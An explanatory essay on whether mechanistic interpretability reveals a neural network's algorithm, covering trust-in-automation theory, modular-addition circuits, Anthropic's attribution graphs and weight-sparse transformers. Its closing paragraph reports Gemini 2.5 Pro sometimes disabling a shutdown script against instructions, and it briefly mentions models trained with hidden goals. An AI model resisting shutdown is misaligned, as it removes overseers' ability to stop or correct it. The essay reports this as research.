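# Does Mechanistic Interpretability Reveal How a Neural Network Reasons?

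## What process knowledge is and what interpretability research measures

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how trained neural networks work by examining their internal computations. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numerical settings called weights, and the language models behind today's chatbots have billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are good enough. The people who ran the training can read every weight and still not know how the network arrives at an answer. Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a network that matter for a given behaviour, work out what each part responds to, and trace how the parts affect one another.

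People want process knowledge partly because they hand decisions to software that they cannot check case by case. Trusting the software seems safer when they know how it works than when they know only that it has worked so far. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability can supply process knowledge, and their disagreement is hard to judge without defining the term. Research on autopilots, ships and factory controllers produced a usable definition well before current AI systems existed.

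### Performance, process and purpose

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineers John D. Lee and Katrina A. See of research on how people rely on machines, opens with cases in which people trusted machines too much or too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See treat both kinds of error as failures of calibration, the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues report in *To Trust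 or Distrust AI* (2024) that this is still the most common definition in research on trust in AI.

Lee and See sort the information that can support this attitude into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability, predictability and record. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people now use it for the intended job. Process is how it operates, specifically the degree to which its algorithms are "appropriate for the situation and able to achieve the operator's goals". They add that operators tend to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and when those algorithms seem capable of achieving the operators' goals in the current situation.

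With the word "seem", Lee and See are describing what makes people trust an algorithm, and a person can understand an algorithm, find it plausible and still be wrong about it. They recognize this and tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They argue that trust guides people when complexity makes complete understanding impractical, so even partial process knowledge can be useful. It can also be limited to one function of a machine. In experiments they review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

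### Four tests

Process knowledge, then, means knowing which algorithm a system uses, in terms a person can follow, well enough to judge whether it suits the situation and the goal. This gives four tests for any account of how a system works:

1. The account states an algorithm, meaning a step-by-step procedure that one could write down without naming the machine's parts.
2. A person can follow it.
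3. The algorithm fits the situation in which the person uses the system.
4. The algorithm can reach the person's goal.

The four-way split is an interpretation. Lee and See offer one definition and one remark about understanding, without separating the conditions. They are worth separating because an account can meet one and fail another. A print-out of a program in machine code states an algorithm that almost nobody can follow. A rule that opens a valve above a certain temperature is easy to follow but unsuitable for a plant with an unreliable thermometer. A route planner can find the shortest road perfectly and still not meet the needs of a driver who wanted the quickest one.

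Lee and See also describe how people can infer a machine's process without seeing any algorithm, either from how the machine performs or from what its designers intended. In one experiment on a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants rated their trust on separate scales, and whether a fault was present affected the process rating more than the other ratings. The participants were apparently revising their view of how the controller worked based on what they saw go wrong.

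Inferring a language model's algorithm from its correct answers is risky. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, had to count the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the right answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29. Anyone who had seen only the lists of 30 would reasonably have concluded that the model was running some sort of counting procedure, but such a procedure would not fail so often on lists of 29. The likely explanation is that "30" appears more often than "29" in ordinary text, and training had rewarded the model for predicting text. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a good record on some inputs is still compatible with many different algorithms, including bad ones, whatever the model's age.

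### Written rules and trained weights

Suppose an engineer programs a dairy pump's controller to slow the flow if the milk is below 72 degrees. The engineer can show that rule to the operator, who can then ask whether the thermometer is in the right place and whether 72 degrees is hot enough to make the milk safe. All four tests can be applied to this rule. Lee and See's advice to designers, which suits a machine like this one, is to show operators the intermediate results in a comprehensible form and, where possible, to simplify the algorithm. They also acknowledge that the automation that performs best sometimes needs algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, and they suggest that a simpler, less capable system could be the better choice in some circumstances.

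Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks "aren't built; they're grown". The engineer knows a trained network's architecture, training objective and weights, but none of these is a procedure for the task that the operator cares about.

In *Whether to trust*, Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of system in a three-month pilot with ten adults who wanted to sleep better. One software agent followed rules that sleep experts had checked. For example, the rules listed 230 mg of caffeine a day as the amount that affects the average person's sleep and 400 mg as the recommended maximum. The other agent used machine-learning models trained on each participant's own data, which were on average 89% accurate for total sleep time. Both agents received the same data and objective. The experts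 could question the rules before anyone relied on them. For the trained models, participants could see how far the recommendations departed from the rule-based ones, a distance Frame and colleagues call the "leap of faith". This comparison of outputs is useful for showing participants where the two agents disagree, but it doesn't explain how the trained models produce their recommendations.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

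*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic trust, which helps to explain what is missing in that case. Trust is intrinsic when it comes from the system's reasoning process. The user must understand the true process, and it must match the user's prior idea of acceptable reasoning. Trust is extrinsic when it comes from the system's behaviour, as judged by test sets, results in actual use or an expert's opinion. In the paper's example, a patient may trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies for her claims, or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses.

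Very few of the people who use a language model will ever study its internals. If a specialist studies them and vouches for the model, the specialist may have process knowledge, but users who rely on the specialist's word have extrinsic trust. Interpretability could therefore matter a great deal to public trust while giving intrinsic trust to very few people.

Jacovi and colleagues' first condition covers tests 1 and 2 and also requires that the account be true of the system. Lee and See had little need to state this requirement, because nobody doubts that the pump runs the rule its engineer wrote. An account of a trained network is a researcher's hypothesis, and the main difficulty is finding out whether the network works that way.

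Their second condition plays roughly the same role as tests 3 and 4, but it is weaker because an algorithm can match a user's expectations and still fail to reach the goal. Some users also can't apply it. A layperson may understand every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist task and gain no intrinsic trust from it, because they don't know what sound reasoning on that task would be. Frame and colleagues argue that experts are in a similar position, citing a breast-cancer study in which a model outperformed six radiologists. In their view, a model that beats the experts has found relationships the experts did not know, so its reasoning must always conflict with theirs, and the experts' trust can be extrinsic at best.

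That "always" looks too strong. A model might outperform radiologists by weighing familiar signs more consistently than they do when tired. The expectations Jacovi and colleagues have in mind can also be quite coarse, for example that a text classifier should not base its decision on the number of commas. An expert could confirm this about a model even if the rest of its reasoning came as a complete surprise.

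### The objects and measures of interpretability

When a network processes an input, each of its internal units takes on a numerical value, called its activation. Interpretability researchers try to describe these activations in terms of *features*, which are units or directions in the activations that researchers match to concepts. For example, one direction might be strongly active whenever the text is in French. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosophical literature for saying that a pattern of activations represents something rather than just correlating with it. The pattern must carry the information, so that a simple classifier could use it to detect French. The network must use the information, so that removing it makes performance on French text worse. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that inserting it while the network processes an English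 sentence makes the network more likely to treat the sentence as French.

Single neurons often make poor features because of *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. The same neuron might then be active for both French text and chemical formulas.

A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network trained to undo the overlap by rewriting the activations as an approximate sum of a few features. Given the activations at the word "Seine", it might return "river", "Paris" and "proper name", each with a strength, plus a remainder that no feature accounts for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses the method has already accepted the theory that features add together linearly and that few of them are active at once. An autoencoder will produce a list of features even if that theory is wrong about the network.

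Knowing which features are active at some point in a network does not explain how they came about. A *transcoder* imitates a layer's computation, from input to output, using sparse features. Where a sparse autoencoder might find "Paris" active after a layer, a transcoder might also show that "France" and "capital city", active before the layer, produced it. Researchers can link such steps into attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt.

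A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. A well-known example centres on induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to be predicted next. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter", they make "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

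Researchers test a proposed circuit by *ablation*, which means replacing a component's activity with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. If replacing the output of the induction heads makes the model stop predicting "Potter", those heads were contributing to the prediction. Ku and colleagues compare such interventions with optogenetics, in which neuroscientists switch neurons on and off with light to identify causes rather than just correlations.

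Researchers usually score a whole circuit by its *faithfulness*, which is how closely the circuit's output, with the rest of the network ablated, matches the full network's output. If the full network gives "Potter" a probability of 80% and the circuit alone gives it 76%, the circuit is highly faithful on that prompt.

A good score of this kind shows that the outputs agree, but it can leave the steps in between unexamined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this agreement behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness. If an explanation E states the steps that a model M goes through over some range of inputs D, it should imply a set of intermediate activations s_i at each layer i. E is explanatorily faithful to the extent that s_i closely matches x_i, the model's actual activations at that layer, for inputs from D. For example, two sorting programs can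 return the same list every time, yet halfway through, one may have the smallest items in place while the other has two sorted halves that it has not yet merged. An explanation that describes the wrong program would still get a perfect score for behavioural faithfulness. Test 1 requires an account of the algorithm the system uses, so the stricter standard is the relevant one.

### What, how and in what material

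In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing machine has to be understood at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The register should add because addition fits how people think shopping ought to work: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the school method of adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the wires and transistors in the register, and Marr mentions a standard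 tic-tac-toe algorithm that two builders implemented in the wooden construction set Tinkertoys.

In Marr's view, the levels are only loosely connected. Several algorithms can carry out the same computation, and many physical systems can carry out the same algorithm. Tests 1 and 2, on whether the account states an algorithm that a person can follow, belong to the middle level. Tests 3 and 4, on whether the account fits the situation and the goal, also draw on the top level. To judge whether a cash register should add, a person needs to know how shopping works, including that a refund is supposed to cancel a purchase. Tracing every wire in the register and writing out its procedure for carrying digits would not supply that knowledge.

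Researchers disagree about where interpretability findings belong on this scheme. Ku and colleagues put circuits, sparse autoencoders and activation patching at the bottom level, alongside the methods of neuroscience. To study algorithms, they turn to cognitive psychology, which uses error patterns and similarity judgements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the bottom level for the matrix multiplications and the chips that run them, about which researchers already know essentially everything. They place explanatory faithfulness at the level of the algorithm, and want explanations detailed enough to turn into a program and run.

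If a circuit is like a finding in anatomy, someone still has to infer the algorithm from it, and Marr urged extreme caution about inferring algorithms from the physiology of neurons. If stating the algorithm is part of the interpretability researcher's job, the work isn't finished until the researcher has done that as well as found the circuit. Ku and colleagues grant that the distinction between algorithm and implementation is less clear in neural networks.

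Research on very small networks suggests that the distinction is worth keeping anyway. Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock, and researchers who analysed networks that had learned it disagreed about how the networks did it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the differing circuits share a single, more abstract algorithm, and that earlier analyses clashed because they compared networks at different levels of abstraction. If so, a circuit diagram alone does not pass test 1, because very different diagrams can represent the same procedure. The paper places the shared algorithm at Marr's top level, so it is not entirely clear whether the networks share a method or only a description of the problem they solve.

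### Three positions

The most ambitious position, and the closest to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, is that networks that generalise well contain algorithms people can understand, and that interpretability can recover them. A more modest position is that interpretability gives partial evidence, which is enough to answer specific questions about specific behaviours but never reveals the whole algorithm. The sceptical position is that even a complete and accurate account of the mechanism would only describe what caused an output, whereas a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of that output.

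## The view that interpretability recovers the network's algorithm

Researchers who hold the ambitious view usually describe their work as reverse engineering. An engineer can take a radio apart and work out its circuit diagram. Nobody drew a diagram for a trained network, but in this view the network still contains a procedure that researchers can recover by studying its parts. Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, has argued that machine learning should be more like the natural sciences and put understanding first. *Zoom In*, which he and his OpenAI colleagues published in 2020, made specific, testable claims about neural networks.

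Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, including Olah, state the goal in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) as reverse engineering models so that people can "assess their fitness for purpose", which comes close to tests 3 and 4. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as completely reverse engineering a model's computations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that researchers need to understand models before the models become far more powerful.

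### Why a network might contain an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a philosophical argument for expecting to find an algorithm inside a network. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis holds that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They contrast this with the view of a trained model as an oracle, which makes predictions without explaining them, so people can believe it only on the basis of its record or its training.

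Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument starts from regularities in the world. A pendulum's position over time follows an equation, so anyone who has the equation and the starting position doesn't need a long table of measurements. Training data come from the world and contain many such regularities. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have learned some of them, whereas a network trained on randomised data can memorise its examples but has nothing to generalise from. A network that generalises therefore has internal structure. They call the ideal description of this structure the network's *ur-explanation*. It describes the computations over learned representations that lead from input to output.

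If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, an interpretability researcher's account is true or false of something inside the network, and is more than a plausible story about its behaviour. People may still be unable to understand the account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file compresses data without necessarily helping anyone understand it. They therefore add a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which states that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is a hopeless project without this principle.

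If the hypothesis is true, test 1 has something to find, and if the conjecture is true, test 2 is achievable. Neither implies that the algorithm is a good one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some models memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and a perfect account of such a model would describe those answers or rules. The conjecture needs evidence from actual networks, and the clearest evidence so far comes from very small ones.

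### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. The inputs run from 0 to 112, and sums of 113 or more wrap around to start again from 0. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

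Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure that the network had learned:

1. It represents each number as a rotation. At frequency k, the number a becomes an angle of 2πka/113. The network mainly uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two rotations using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
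3. For each possible answer c, it rotates back by c and takes the cosine, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The cosine is 1, its highest value, when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the cosines for the five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which wraps round to 17. When c is 17, a + b − c is exactly 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1 and the total is 5. When c is 18, each angle falls short of a whole number of turns. The five cosines are then 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to −1.97, well below the total for 17.

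With only one frequency, the correct answer would outscore some wrong answers by much less. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 17, but across all five frequencies 25 scores only about 1.4. The real network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, so its scores are not exactly these. A weighted sum of the same five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

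A good fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues ran ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output scores made its loss, a measure of error, much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with formulas based on their account, which raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. According to their account, only ten directions in that layer's activations matter. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing only those ten made the network do worse than random guessing. The parts that the account leaves out apparently made the network's predictions slightly worse overall.

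Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers watch it form. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's performance on unseen pairs hardly changed, but its performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came later, as training removed what the network had memorised. Anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the change for thousands of passes, which is a good reason to want to know how a network works as well as how well it performs.

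The account passes all four tests. It states a procedure, a person who knows some trigonometry can follow it, and the total is highest at the right answer for every pair of inputs the network can receive. But nobody needs process knowledge in this case, because a computer can check all 12,769 answers in moments. Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits.

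Later researchers found related procedures elsewhere. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes follow-up work that extended the idea from rotations to other operations, including combining permutations. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It also confirms, by intervening on the weights, that the frequencies matter for accuracy.

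### The same task, two algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that even nearly identical networks can learn different procedures for modular addition, so researchers can't study one and assume the rest are alike. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which moves information between positions in the text and sets how much weight each position gets. In the other, they held those weights constant.

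The network with ordinary attention used a version of the procedure above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Adding 3 to 10 on a clock face means starting at 10 and moving 3 hours further, to 1. The other network used what they call the Pizza, which finds the point halfway between the two inputs' positions on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all come to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line that joins 2 and 8. The network therefore only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

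The Pizza has trouble telling sums apart when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In the formula for the scores, the Pizza multiplies the Clock's cosine by |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which is close to zero for such inputs. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

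They used this difference to tell the networks apart. In the constant-attention network, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they isolated single circles, that formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They also measured how sensitive the scores were to small changes in the internal representation of each input, since the Pizza treats the two inputs alike and the Clock generally doesn't. The constant-attention network scored 99% on this measure, where 100% means identical sensitivity to both inputs, and the other network scored 33%.

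A list of correct sums would not have distinguished the networks. Someone who could see the scores for every possible answer might have noticed the first clue without looking inside. But the measurements of sensitivity and the experiments on single circles did require internal access, and they support the claim that inspection can settle which algorithm a network uses.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that fit neither description neatly. Some ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures. So even on a task this simple, some networks are much easier to explain than others.

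Both accounts pass tests 1 and 2, and the difference between them matters most for test 3. Inputs that are nearly opposite on the network's circles are a reason to worry about a Pizza network but not a Clock network. The later argument that the circuits share one abstract algorithm may well be correct, but a description at that level could leave out the weakness that a user needs to know about.

### From an explanation to a proof

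If people understand how a network gets its answers, they should be able to prove something about how often it is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of small transformers that read a list of K numbers and output the largest.

Running the network on every possible list would prove its exact accuracy, but would take a lot of computation. With 100 possible numbers and lists of four, there are 100 million lists, and each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 100. A good explanation reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A checker could then compare the attention scores for each of the 4,950 pairs of different numbers, confirm that the network copies each of the 100 numbers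 correctly, and draw a conclusion about all 100 million lists.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's philosophical paper, describes the general method. Researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. They want the bound to be close to the true accuracy and the proof to need little computation. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs. They also found that the bound can be used to grade an explanation, because a more faithful explanation supports a tighter bound.

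The bounds were weaker because no explanation matched the trained weights exactly. In the example above, each attention score would equal the explanation's prediction plus a small irregular error. On most lists these errors would partly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for a list on which they all shift the result towards the wrong answer. These allowances accumulate from one part of the network to the next, until the guaranteed accuracy is far below the real accuracy. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors" and suggest that future researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases rather than the worst case.

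A tight bound of this kind meets test 4 more directly than any other case here, because it connects the algorithm to a guarantee about the goal. Such a guarantee requires a mathematical definition of the goal, which is easy to give for "output the largest number" but not for "give sound medical advice". Gross and colleagues worked only with one-layer, attention-only networks, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. *Evaluating Explanations* lists later work on the method by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025.

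### Tracing the steps of a language model

A language model does far more than a single arithmetic task, so researchers can't start by writing down the procedure it should have learned. Anthropic's researchers instead trace what the model does on one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how they build an attribution graph for this purpose.

They begin with a transcoder, which imitates a transformer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. These layers alternate with attention layers and process the information at each position in the text. In this version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers, which keeps the graphs simpler. Training penalises the transcoder for departing from the real outputs and for using many features at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model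 that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features.

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a rough copy of the original model, called a replacement model. On a small test model, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next word as the original in half of the cases tested, which excluded easy predictions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt, using the original model's attention patterns and adding error nodes to correct the transcoder's errors. The corrected copy has the same output as the original on that prompt, but they warn that the two may still use different mechanisms.

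Next they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the weight that connects the two. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. Because the attention patterns are fixed, contributions from different features add up. The drawback of fixing the patterns is that the graph shows which information moved from one word to another but not why.

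Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program keeps the ones that most affect the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers group related features by hand, name the groups and draw a simpler diagram. They then change the activity of these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the diagram.

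Lindsey and colleagues used this method on a prompt that ends with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. The graph contained the two-step route. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

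The researchers tested the diagram by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. One would expect these effects if the model processed the two parts of the question separately and combined them near the end.

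Their most persuasive test replaced the features for one state with those for another. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must have a step that takes a state and finds its capital. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some required a stronger intervention.

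Lindsey and colleagues also report that the two-step route coexists with "shortcut" reasoning. This complicates the claim that they have recovered the algorithm, because the model apparently uses at least two methods. The swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer when researchers intervene on it strongly, but not how much each route contributes without intervention. Their relative contributions would matter if the routes disagreed. In a story where Dallas has become part of Oklahoma, the two-step route might lead to Oklahoma City and the shortcut to Austin, and a reader could not tell from the published diagram which answer to expect.

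The shortcut, a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", might come from the transcoder rather than from Claude. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which this type of transcoder can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The two-step route has better support because the researchers tested it on the original model.

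The same researchers sometimes found things they did not expect, which is a point in the method's favour. When they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, they expected it to write each line without planning and choose a rhyme at the end. But in one poem they found features for "rabbit" active before the model began the line that ends in that word. Changing those features at that point changed the ending. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they investigated.

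On the Dallas prompt, the account passes test 2 easily, although some of its clarity comes from groups the researchers made by hand. The two-step route, "find the state, then find its capital", is a real algorithm that suits the question, so that part of the account passes tests 3 and 4. The account only partly passes test 1, because it describes one of the model's routes on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs and say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

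Some of these difficulties come from relying on an imperfect copy of the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. They trace circuits through the neurons directly, so they don't need to train a separate network to supply the features.

### Networks trained to be readable

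Another way to avoid the copy is to train the original network so that people can read it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections, which limits how much it can mix unrelated functions.

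They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance.

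The simplest circuit they describe closes a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double, as Python requires. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The procedure is easy to follow and clearly suits the task.

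A second circuit shows more clearly why it is useful to know a model's process. The model has to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and writes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues saw that averaging was a poor way to count, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens (the words and symbols that a model reads) but only 0.02 among 100. A long nested list should therefore cause the model to write one bracket when it needs two.

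It did, both in the isolated circuit and in the complete model. Stray opening brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. Ordinary networks of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to sparse training. Researchers understood the algorithm well enough to see that it didn't suit certain situations, and then confirmed this by experiment. Because the account passes tests 1 and 2, it reveals that the model fails tests 3 and 4 on long lists. This is a success for interpretability, since calibrated trust includes knowing when a model is unreliable.

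Gao and colleagues are less certain about the more complicated circuits. They are "confident" about the circuit for quotation marks and "reasonably confident" about the one for brackets. For a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, they say only what they "believe". They chose all three because they seemed simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. They acknowledge that fixing the other components at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches the model's computation. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's computation.

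Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, took the work further by studying single weights without choosing a task first. For each weight, they found where in a body of text setting it to zero changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". To check a rule, they kept the weight on only where the rule applied. If the rule was right, this restored most of the performance lost by removing the weight entirely, while keeping it on only where the rule did not apply restored little.

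They counted a rule only if it reliably held on text not used to write it. They could explain 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and about 10% in a second, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary network with the same design as the second and 0.4% in another ordinary network. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights remain unexplained. The rules also describe when a weight matters rather than what it contributes, so even a complete set would not be an algorithm or pass test 1.

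The larger obstacle is the computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models to reach the frontier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes it as difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

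Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators that convert the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this method to study a narrow but important behaviour of a large model, such as deception, without explaining everything else the model does.

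They also consider the more pessimistic possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways no simple description can capture. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism would then be false for the models people most want to understand, and better tools or more computing power would not change that.

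## The view that interpretability gives partial evidence on particular questions

Even if no simple description captures how capable models work, researchers could still find out whether a model represents a certain concept or whether a certain feature affected an answer. People who hold this view treat such findings as evidence to combine with the results of ordinary testing.

One such question is why language models sometimes make up facts about people they have no information on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes how Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando studied this with sparse autoencoders. They found features whose activity depended on whether the model knew facts about the person or thing named in the prompt. By changing this activity, they could make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't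 know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. So the model represents whether a name is familiar, and that representation affects whether it answers. The experiment does not show how the model retrieves a fact once it has recognised the name, or most of what else happens between question and answer.

### Why the DeepMind team changed course

The DeepMind team wrote the post to explain why it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. It was disappointed with its own progress and that of others. Superposition can spread a feature across layers as well as neurons. Current models write long chains of reasoning and use other software as they work, so there is much more to explain than one pass through a network. Ablations are hard to interpret because of "self-repair", in which other parts of the network make up for the missing component. The team also sees no sign that the errors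 of sparse autoencoders will go away, or that networks trained to be readable will become cheap enough for frontier models. It doesn't rule out full reverse engineering with more time, and calls it one bet among several.

The team now recommends that researchers choose a *proxy task*, which has an objective result and stands in for the problem they care about. For example, one group can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether another group can find it. The team also advises trying the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes, and using complicated ones only when those fail.

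In one of its own investigations, the team answered a question about process using the simplest methods, without examining any activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it received a warning that the machine would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to let the shutdown happen, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

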